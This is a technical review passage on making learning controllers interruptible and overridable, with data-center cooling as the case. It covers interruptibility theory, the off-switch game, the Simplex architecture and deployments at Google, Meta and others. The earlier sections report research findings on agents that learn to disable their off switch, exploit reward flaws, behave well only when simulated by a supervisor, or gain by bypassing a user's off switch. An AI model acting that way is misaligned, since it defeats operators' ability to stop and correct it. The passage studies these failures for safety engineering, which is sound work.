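where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ the policy that takes over, such as a fallback controller. $I(s)$ is 1 if there is a call for a stop in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the system obeys the call. The learner is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising toward 1 still lets $\pi$ approach the best policy for the task without stops. It then learns to act as if nobody will ever stop it again.

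Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, show what this requires. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. When action $a$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move $Q(s,a)$ toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning's target assumes the best next action, whatever happens next. Sarsa's target uses the action that actually follows, which may be the interrupter's choice.

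Suppose route A gives a reward of 1 per step, route B gives 0.9, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. Without stops, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1.8. Now suppose someone stops the learner half the time on the second step of A, and a stopped step gives no reward. Route A is then worth at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75$, where the final 0.5 is the value of all later steps at full reward. Sarsa will learn to choose B, while Q-learning will still value A at 2. Orseau and Armstrong use this example to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. They make it so with a small change, in which Sarsa computes its target with an action drawn from its own policy, even when the interrupter chose a different one.

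The proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner can reach every state from every other, so it does not cover irreversible damage. It also assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. If stops always worked in some state, the learner would never find out what its own actions do there, so the proof needs $\theta_t$ to stay below 1. One permitted schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, with $c'$ no greater than 1. With $c' = 1$ and a decision every five minutes, about 8.6% of calls to stop would still have no effect after a year, and each failure would last at least five minutes. A smaller $c'$ makes stops more reliable but slows exploration. No operator would accept a stop button that sometimes does nothing, so the operator of a real plant would make the handover certain and give up this part of the guarantee.

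Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealized learner that can cope with any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, including those where some mistakes can't be undone. The result compares the learner with the best policy from the situation it has already reached, so a controller that ruins a chiller can still pass this test if it then acts as well as possible with the remaining equipment. Their paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible. It also leaves open how to handle scheduled stops, which a learner should prepare for, for example by cooling a building before maintenance. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several learners that people can interrupt separately.

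### Overrides in simulated tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested interruptibility in a small simulated warehouse. The short path to the goal crosses a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ends. A button on a longer path disables the interruption. A2C, which learns from the policy it is following, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on changing the code so that it learned from the action the system executed during an interruption instead of the action it had proposed. In a plant, the training log would likewise have to record the fallback controller's commands.

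*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any difference between the proposed and executed actions, including those caused by safety filters or damaged equipment. In one test, an agent could exploit a flaw in its reward function, but a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. Ordinary Sarsa chose a less rewarding, unsupervised task. An evolution strategy, which searches for whatever policy gets the most reward, behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm's learned behavior was the same in all 100 of its training runs.

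Because Q-learning ignores the supervisor, its faults are easy to see, but a filter may have to block the same bad command indefinitely. In another test, taken from Leike and colleagues, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later actions mostly random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. A controller that disregards overrides may therefore also disregard a valve that has begun to stick. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes separate the two cases by choosing what to record. If the data contain the proposed action, the learner treats the modification as part of how the world works and learns to avoid it.

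### Agents that can reason about being stopped

An agent that plans ahead might resist a stop it has never experienced, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose that it should instead be uncertain about what people want and treat their decisions as evidence. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off. If $U$ is the action's value to the person and $\pi^H(U)$ the probability that the person allows it, the advantage of waiting is

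$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A person who allows exactly the actions with $U \ge 0$ removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so $\Delta$ is never negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that may book a hotel worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, because the user will approve 60% of the time and those bookings are worth 30 on average.

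The advantage of asking depends on how well the person decides. If the user answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 5, and the assistant would do better to book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. An agent that is certain of the person's preferences will wait only if the person is perfectly rational. Greater uncertainty gives the agent more incentive to wait, but too much makes it less useful, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

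The main objection is that the agent may know things the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an assistant with code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely and have these payoffs if the code runs:

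| Computer | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$ if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Even a perfectly rational user therefore gains from an assistant that sometimes bypasses the off switch. In some cases, giving the user more information makes the best assistant ask less often. A controller that reads 50 sensors while its operator sees only a summary screen is in a similar position to this assistant.

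Bypassing the user raises the payoff only if the assistant's model is right, and operators want an off switch largely for the times when it is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the agent's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey. Small communication errors can matter too. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking is the worse choice when the chance of mishearing the answer exceeds about 1.2%. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with several ranked ones, so that no gain on the task can outweigh obedience to a shutdown command.

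A controller that can only write setpoints cannot disable its switch, but it could still learn to avoid conditions in which operators intervene. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on a weaker assumption, such as the correctness of one small verified module. Control engineers had already built similar systems.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to let factories try new control software without risking a shutdown (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). They describe a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had halted production. Their Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and decision logic that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*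 (2021) notes that the complex controller can be a neural network or a human pilot.

Let $R_F$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits. The decision logic accepts a command from the complex controller only if every state that might result lies in $R_F$. Otherwise the simple controller takes over while the plant is still in $R_F$, so it can keep the plant safe. This guarantee depends on the predictions of the next state, the simple controller, and the decision logic all being correct. It holds for any complex controller, even one that chooses commands maliciously. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the simple controller and the decision logic must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the guarantee.

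$R_F$ is usually smaller than the full set of recoverable states, because it depends on what one fallback controller will do. In the server room described earlier, the standby chiller has to start within four minutes of the loss of cooling, so a fallback controller that waited for 15 minutes of warm water, as the standard sequence does, could not save the servers. A faster controller might still be able to save them, but the room would already be outside $R_F$.

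The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes its normal flight controller as new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have over 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilize. A similar restriction in a cooling plant would give up some energy savings so that the fallback works.

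Few building controllers have been verified this thoroughly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. Engineers could then use model-predictive control, which is otherwise hard to verify, as the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still used Simplex as its basis for controlling systems with learned components.

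### The time available for a stop

Switching helps only if it happens soon enough:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{handover}} < t_{\text{limit}}$$

Here $t_{\text{limit}}$ is the time the plant takes to reach its limit after trouble begins. The handover is complete only when the new controller's actions have taken effect, so the handover time includes the time a chiller needs to deliver cold water.

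In a hypothetical case, a room is 7 °C below its temperature limit and starts to warm by 1 °C a minute. The controller reports every five minutes, and the operator needs three minutes to understand a report and order a stop. If the warming starts just after a report, the stop comes at minute eight, one minute after the room reaches its limit, even if the handover takes no time.

Testing could easily miss this. If the trouble is equally likely to begin at any point between reports, the stop is late only one time in five, and five drills at random times would all succeed about 33% of the time. Reporting every three minutes would cut the worst case to six minutes and leave less than one minute for the handover. Operators could also keep the room more than 8 °C below its limit, which would use more energy, or let software order the stop. For one arrangement, in which three computers monitor one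 another, Sha and colleagues prove that the system takes control away from a faulty controller within twice the longest sampling period after the fault becomes detectable. That is two minutes with one-minute sampling, but ten with five-minute sampling, which is too long for this room. A switch that relies on a person, like the one at the two commercial cooling sites, can protect only against problems that develop more slowly than the person reacts.

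### Disturbances from the handover, and systems with no safe "off"

The handover can itself disturb the plant, because the two controllers may have different targets. If the learning controller has been holding the chilled water at 10 °C and the fallback controller's setpoint is 6 °C, the setpoint drops by 4 °C at once, and several machines may start together. A PID loop whose integral term has been building up while the loop was not in control can make this worse. The fallback controller also has to start from the current state of the equipment, including any chiller that the learning controller has just stopped and that a timer prevents from restarting.

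Sha and colleagues reduce the disturbance during software upgrades by running the new controller on live data and switching to it only once its output has settled. In an emergency there is no time to wait, so the fallback controller must already be running and tracking the plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead blends the two controllers' commands with weights that change gradually. Blending suits temperatures and valve positions better than on/off decisions, because a plant cannot run half of one chiller schedule and half of another. Blending a safe command with an unsafe one may also produce an unsafe command.

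Returning control raises the same problem. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) explains that in the traditional design the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. The paper adds a way to retrain the learning controller and switch back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return once the system is safe and stable. Without such a condition, the system could keep switching between controllers and wear out the equipment.

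A warehouse robot can usually stop moving safely, but a server room cannot go without cooling for long, and an aircraft in flight needs a controller at every moment. An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. If someone switches off a controller directing 100 MW of battery output and the batteries stop too, other sources must replace that power almost immediately or the grid's frequency will fall. Disconnecting customers can restore the balance but leaves them without power, and shutting down the whole grid causes a blackout. A stop command on a grid therefore has to transfer control to another working controller. Sha and colleagues provide a separate safety controller for equipment that is not fail-safe, meaning it can cause damage when its control fails. The proof of safe interruptibility holds for any interruption policy, including one that causes a blackout, so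 engineers have to decide for themselves which controller should take over.

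## Company reports from routine operation: Google's data centers and later systems

When Google gave a learning controller direct control of cooling at several data centers in 2018, it had to decide what should take over from the controller, and how. Most public knowledge of that system comes from Google's own short posts, which describe the safeguards in some detail but not how often they were needed.

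### From advice to direct control

Google first used neural networks to model its data centers. In *Better data centers through machine learning*, Kava (2014) writes that Jim Gao, an engineer, began the work during time Google sets aside for projects outside an employee's job.

By 2016 the networks were producing recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, report that the team trained them on records from thousands of sensors. One ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could check each recommendation against the operating limits. In a test at a live data center, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling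 by 40% and the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.17.

Operators still had to carry out the system's recommendations themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines. But implementing them took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work. The direct controller that followed makes a decision every five minutes, which would take a person 9.6 hours a day at two minutes per decision.

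Direct control removed a safeguard, the operator's chance to refuse a recommendation before it was carried out. An operator may know something that no sensor detects, such as that a technician is about to work on a pump. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), an article from *MIT Technology Review*, Kava says that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more. The advisory period had given them time to compare the system's recommendations with their own judgment. That period probably also improved the data, since operators who followed the advice sometimes ran the plant at settings they would not have used under the old rules.

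### The five-minute cycle and the eight safeguards

The controller ran in the cloud. Every five minutes it took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. From the combinations that met its safety constraints, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent the commands to the data center. The local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

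Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, most of them in a single line, so the table's account of which failures the safeguards address is based partly on how such mechanisms usually work.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The networks misjudge an unfamiliar action | Before the action |
| Two-layer verification | A command breaks a known limit, or the cloud software has a fault | Before the action |
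| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Readings or commands go out of date | During operation |
| Continuous monitoring | An approved action has an unexpected effect | During the action |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | The controller has violated a constraint | After the violation |
| Smooth transfer during failover | The takeover disturbs the equipment | During the takeover |
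| Rules and heuristics as backup | The plant needs another controller once the AI is off | After the takeover |
| Human override | The software misses a problem that a person notices | At any time |

In two-layer verification, the cloud software checks each action against constraints that the operators define, and the local system then checks it against its own. The second check can stop a bad command even if the cloud software fails completely. A harmful action that both sets of constraints allow will still get through, unless the controller has already discarded it for low confidence. The uncertainty estimate behind that filter won't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

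The automatic failover begins only after a constraint is violated, whereas the Simplex architecture switches while the simple controller can still keep the plant within its limits. To get the same protection from a failover, operators have to set the constraint well short of the point where damage occurs. In the earlier server-room example, where the standby chiller has to start within four minutes, the failover would have to trigger at a rise of 4 °C or less, even if the backup rules started the chiller immediately.

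Gamble and Gao do not define the "neutral state", but the cooling must stay on in it because the servers are still running. An automatic failover presumably hands control to the site's conventional rules, as happens when operators leave AI control.

A controller in the cloud depends more on its communication link than one on site does. If the link fails, the equipment may keep following the last setpoints while the weather and the server load change. The local system has to detect the failure and switch to its own rules. Gamble and Gao do not say how many missed cycles would trigger the switch.

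According to the *MIT Technology Review* article, a manager can also watch the system, see how confident it is about each proposed change, and intervene. Knowing when to intervene may be hard. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) describes a tornado watch at a Midwestern site, during which the controller chose settings that the operators found counterintuitive. When examined more closely, the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions. But operators who have seen strange commands turn out well may take longer to override a bad one. Saving energy may also be the wrong priority during a tornado watch, when a site might prefer to keep extra cooling in reserve in case it loses power.

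Google also deliberately confined the controller to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings. This protection does not depend on the networks' predictions or on anyone reacting in time. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening would make the existing safety record less informative, because trouble-free months at moderate settings are weak evidence that more extreme settings are safe.

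### What the savings figures leave out

Cooling efficiency, which Google measured in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control launched and around 30% better nine months later. A ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kW. For example, a plant that had used 0.60 kW per ton would have used about 0.53 at launch and 0.42 after nine months. Jonathan Koomey, a specialist in data-center energy use, told *MIT Technology Review* that cooling takes about 10% of a center's energy. On that estimate, a 30% saving on cooling reduces the site's total energy use by 3%.

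Gamble and Gao attribute the growing improvement to data. Their graph plots the improvement beside the number of training examples, which rose from about 12 million to over 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. But other changes over those months could have contributed, including the weather, the server load, repairs and the engineers' revisions to the software. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. The graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, but if its first points averaged only the months since launch, part of the later rise could reflect the arrival of winter.

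Google's baseline for the controller was performance "before AI control". If that period came before the advisory system, the initial 12% includes improvements that operators had already made by following its advice. Evans and Gao used a better comparison in 2016, when they turned the recommendations on and off at the same site. In their graph of a typical day, PUE fell sharply when the recommendations came on and rose again when they went off. Weather and equipment change little within a day, although a single day cannot establish the average saving over a year. Because the two results use different measures and baselines, the gap between 40% and 30% does not measure how much Google gave up by narrowing the operating range.

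Gamble and Gao give no counts of overrides, failovers or constraint violations, which is their main omission on safety. Without these counts, readers cannot check the claim that the system operates "safely and dependably" or compare it with the conventional rules, which may also break limits sometimes. Frequent failovers would mean harmful actions were getting past the earlier checks, and frequent overrides might mean operators were seeing problems the software missed. According to the trade journal Electronics Cooling, much of the data from Google's work over the previous two years remained unpublished in 2018.

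Even a perfect record would have put only a loose upper limit on the rate of rare accidents. Gamble and Gao mention "multiple" data centers without saying how many. If five had each run for nine months without a serious failure, those 45 combined months would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.8 per site per year.

### Whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning

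Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning", but the *MIT Technology Review* article does, and it compares their system to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Dalal and colleagues had already cited the 2016 system as an industrial use of reinforcement learning. However, Evans and Gao describe that system's networks as trained to make predictions, and operators carried out the actions.

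Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, will not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control. The best evidence that it was comes from Luo and colleagues, whose team included DeepMind and Google staff. They call the core reinforcement-learning algorithm in their commercial-building trials "similar to" the one in Google's data centers. The differences they mention are mainly in the plants, as the buildings had several chillers to coordinate and less steady demand. This is close to the primary source Rawat asks for, but "similar" doesn't specify which parts the two algorithms shared.

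The terms "model-predictive control" and "reinforcement learning" overlap. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) describe their work as reinforcement learning in the abstract of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*.

For safety, it matters more whether Google's controller deliberately tried unfamiliar actions. Luo and colleagues' program did, sometimes favoring an action because its networks predicted different results. Google's controller discarded low-confidence actions. It kept learning as its own operation produced more data, so it may have experimented among high-confidence actions, but Gamble and Gao do not say whether it did. The 2018 results are therefore reasonable evidence that a learning controller can save energy within a restricted range, but weak evidence about safe exploration.

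### Meta's airflow controller

Meta moved the trial and error into a simulator, which its engineers built from physical equations for the buildings' cooling and heat flow. Meta (2022) warns that a single miscalculation during an experiment on a live data center could cause problems such as a loss of power.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains how the program is trained. The program starts from a state recorded in real operation and tries many actions in the simulator, which predicts the next state and reward for each. The program then trains its policy on the pairs of states and actions that earned the most reward. The simulator can also supply conditions missing from the records.

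The finished policy controls only the supply airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the fans blow air to the servers. Most of Meta's data centers at the time used outdoor air, cooled and humidified with water mist, and had to keep the air between 18 and 30 °C. If the fans supply too little air, hot exhaust can flow back into the servers' intakes. Meta therefore wants to limit the temperature rise on the intake side or keep the air pressure there higher than on the exhaust side.

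The policy has directly controlled airflow in a pilot region since 2021. Over the first few years it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. In an ideal fan, power rises with the cube of airflow, so a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less airflow. Airflow is one of the safer settings to give a learning controller. If a hall starts to warm, the fans can usually speed up again quickly, whereas a stopped chiller may have to wait for a timer before restarting.

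The safety of this approach depends heavily on the simulator. Meta tested the simulator on a storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature stayed below freezing for ten days and fell as low as −2 °F (−19 °C). The engineers gave it the starting conditions, then only the outdoor temperature, server load and setpoints for the next 15 days. Its predictions of the supply air temperature were off by an average of 0.5 °F (0.3 °C). On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

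These errors are small, especially since the storm was well outside normal conditions. But the storm tested only extreme cold, when the building could warm the incoming air with heat from the servers. Meta gives no separate result for a heat wave or a failed fan. An average can also hide larger, brief errors, which matter when the temperature is close to its limit. The simulator could also be less accurate when the policy chooses lower airflow than the old rules did, because the engineers would have fewer measurements to check it against.

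Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range under the learned policy. Like Google, it does not say how often operators intervened. It also does not describe a filter on the policy's commands or a procedure for returning control to the building management system, which previously calculated the airflow.

In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centers. *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) confirms that Meta still uses reinforcement learning to help optimize cooling. The published savings come from halls cooled with outdoor air, so they may not apply to the new designs that Meta is building for AI.

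### Other operators and the route into service

Equinix, which rents data-center space to other companies, lets its model learn on the real plant. The company's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes how the model makes small changes to the temperature and humidity of the airflow, observes the results, and repeats the kinds of changes that reduced energy use. Equinix deliberately kept the model's inputs simple.

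Small steps limit the harm from any one mistake if the effect of each step appears before the next one. Ten steps of 0.5 °C still warm the air by 5 °C, so the program also needs a fixed outer limit. It must also account for weather and server load when it evaluates a change. Otherwise a change made just before a cool evening will look successful, and the program may repeat it on a hot afternoon.

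NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a proof of concept in July 2026 for a system that predicts servers' temperatures and adjusts the cooling, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) notes that data-center management software increasingly includes AI for cooling, but that several obstacles still prevent widespread use, and researchers have called for methods that operators can trust.

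Published research offers little independent evidence to compare with the companies' figures. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classifies 28 studies of control methods, of which 18 used only simulation and five involved physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified each paper from its abstract, so the counts may not be exact. The paper also cites a review in which reported savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%, with similarly wide ranges for simpler methods. These numbers cannot show which method is best because the studies used such different baselines.

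*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, outlines a gradual route from simulation to control. Engineers first train the controller and build its safety layer in simulation, then test it with real control hardware. Next they run it in "shadow mode" at a data center, where it receives live readings and calculates commands that the plant does not carry out. It gets limited, supervised control of less critical equipment only after this stage.

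Shadow mode can reveal faulty sensors, missing data and commands that an operator would never accept, without risk to the plant. Because the existing controller still runs the plant, however, engineers cannot observe how it would have responded to the new commands. Google's advisory system did provide that information whenever operators followed its recommendations, but this required manual work that the operators eventually asked to be rid of.

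## Live trials in data centers: limited exploration and learning from records

To save energy, a learning controller has to know how the cooling system responds to settings that the old controller rarely used. Lazic and colleagues gathered this information by letting a program randomly vary the cooling of a large, live Google data center for three hours, within fixed limits. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy on more than a year of records from a live commercial data center in China before running it there.

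Both teams controlled the cooling units in the server room. Each unit has a fan that blows air over coils of chilled water and a valve that sets how much water flows through them. The cold air enters cold aisles between the racks, passes through the servers and exits into hot aisles. The programs set the fan speeds and valve openings directly, so they replaced PID loops instead of choosing setpoints for them.

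### Three hours of random steps

Lazic and colleagues' program explored by taking a random walk in every control:

$$u_i^c[t+1] = \max\big(u^c_{\min},\; \min(u^c_{\max},\; u_i^c[t] + v_i^c)\big), \qquad v_i^c \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta^c, \Delta^c)$$

Here $u_i^c[t]$ is the command for control $c$ (the fan or the valve) of unit $i$ at step $t$. Every 30 seconds the program adds a random amount between $-\Delta^c$ and $\Delta^c$ to the command and clips the result to the permitted range.

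The range is meant to prevent overheating. The team based it on historical data, and suggests that a site without such data start with a narrow range and widen it gradually. The step limit protects fans and valves, which large, sudden changes may wear out over time, but the limit also slows recovery. Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 80% of full speed and change by up to 5 percentage points per step. If the room overheats while the fan is at 40%, it needs eight steps, or four minutes, to reach 80%.

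The range limits apply to each control separately. Past records may include slow fans on some nights and nearly closed valves on others, but never both on a busy afternoon. The random walk is informative because it can reach that combination, but staying within the range limits doesn't establish that the combination is safe. Because the units move independently, neighboring units are unlikely to all run low at once. If each of six neighboring fans spends a quarter of its time in the lowest quarter of its range, all six will be there together in about one step in 4,096, and the exploration lasted only 360 steps.

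A peer reviewer of Lazic and colleagues' paper asked whether the team had limited only the step size or had also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published version describes both limits on the commands but mentions no temperature at which exploration would stop.

From the exploration data the program learned a linear model:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

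The vector $x$ contains temperatures and air pressures, $u$ the commands, and $d$ the conditions that the program cannot control, which are the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The program has to learn the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$. It started with a model that predicted no change. The engineers assumed that each sensor responds only to nearby units and that similar parts of the floor follow the same equations. Because of these assumptions, and because dozens of units varied independently, each 30-second step supplied many examples for the same small set of parameters, and three hours were enough to learn them.

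The program then used the model for model-predictive control, replanning every 30 seconds. It minimized a combined penalty for fan speed, water use and the distance of temperatures and pressures from their targets. The program still could not exceed the limits on commands, but a high temperature only added to the penalty.

### Exploration compared with records and with PID

To find out whether exploration was worthwhile, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each model control the floor for about a day. The average cost of fan power and water was 110.2 for the model trained on the three hours of exploration. It was 117.9 for the model trained on a week of ordinary records from the PID loops, 56 times as much data, and 140.4 for the model trained on three hours in which the program always took the action that looked best instead of exploring.

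The ordinary records were less useful because the PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model could fit those records by learning that difference, without learning what the valve does.

Exploration's advantage over ordinary records is less certain than it appears from these averages, which include only the times and units with temperature and pressure close to their targets (77% to 88% of the data). Over all the data, the costs were 115.9 with exploration, 116.6 with the records and 139.9 without deliberate exploration. Lazic and colleagues caution that these overall figures are not directly comparable, partly because the controller trained on records missed its targets more often. The exploration model was also the cheapest at every combination of water temperature and server load that they examined. But each model was tested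 for only one day, and only the model without deliberate exploration had clearly different costs from the others both in the near-target data and over all the data.

The team gave the learned controller the same targets as the existing PID loops and compared one day of its operation with a week of PID control.

| Incoming water | Server load | Average cost, PID | Average cost, learned controller |
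|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller was 18% cheaper overall than PID according to the cost formula, but PID was cheaper when the water was cool and the load low. PID also held the temperature closer to its target. The formula only approximates the actual cost of power and water. In dollars, the learned controller saved 6%, or about 9% when it regulated the cold aisles directly and ran them slightly warmer.

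### How offline reinforcement learning works

Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and results. They ruled out experiments during training because no temperature violation is acceptable in a commercial data center, and they ruled out simulators because they consider it too hard to make one accurate for a server room. Their data, recorded every five minutes, included about 180,000 samples from 20 months in one room and 140,000 from 15 months in another.

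The main difficulty is that the learner may overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the records. Suppose the old controller always ran a fan at about 60%, and the learner correctly estimates the long-term value of this action as 10. The records contain no examples of running the fan at 20%, and the learner's neural network estimates the value of doing so as 13 when it is really −5. The learner will choose 20% if it picks the action with the highest estimated value. If it could experiment, it would soon discover the mistake, possibly damaging the servers in the process. With only fixed records, it can't correct the mistake, which spreads to other estimates because the learner uses the estimated value of one state to calculate the values of the states leading to it.

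Offline methods therefore discourage the policy from straying far from the records. Zhan and colleagues' policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell\big(s,\pi(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value, $\pi(s)$ the policy's action in state $s$, and $a$ the action in the records. The squared term penalizes departures from the recorded action. The last term comes from two learned models of the room, one that predicts the change from the present state to the next and one that predicts the change back. If the two predictions for an action don't cancel out, the models probably don't understand that action, and the policy receives a penalty for choosing it. Like Lazic and colleagues, the team also told the models which sensors and cooling units are close together.

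These precautions help explain how the team could learn from ordinary records, which had been of limited use at Google. Records covering 15 to 20 months also contain more variation in load than records from a single week.

### Temperature as a penalty

The reward trades energy against temperature:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho}\big) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

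For each cooling unit $m$, $f_m$ is the fan speed, $o_m$ the valve opening and $L_m$ the temperature of the air leaving the unit. $T_n$ is the reading of cold-aisle sensor $n$, and $\rho$ and $\rho_L$ are temperature thresholds. Fan speed is cubed to match the fans' power use.

The temperature penalty is soft, meaning that it rises smoothly through the limit. Before weighting, a sensor adds about 0.05 to the penalty at 3 °C below the limit, 0.31 at 1 °C below, 0.69 at the limit, and 1.31 at 1 °C above.

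The protection this gives depends on the weights, which Zhan and colleagues set so that each term averaged 1 in the historical data. If the old controller had always kept the cold aisles 3 °C below the limit, letting them warm to 1 °C below it would increase the penalty by about 5.4, while stopping every fan and closing every valve would gain only about 2. A policy that predicted temperatures correctly would never accept that warming to save energy. But if the old controller had kept the aisles right at the limit, warming them by another 1 °C would add only 0.9, and a large enough energy saving could outweigh it. The same formula is therefore much safer at a site that has been run cautiously. On a small test system, the team multiplied the temperature weight by 5 and by 10, and the policy stayed within the limit every time while using a similar amount of energy.

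Regardless of its weights, the penalty affects the policy only during training, and the paper describes no safety filter to check the policy's commands. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety under some conditions, and suggest handling constraints separately in future work.

They did smooth the policy's commands, sending the cooling units the average of its latest action and the four before it. This prevents abrupt changes but delays the response to an emergency. If the policy raises a fan from 50% to 100%, the fan goes to 60% at once, 70% after five minutes and 100% only after 20 minutes.

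### From four cooling units to the whole room

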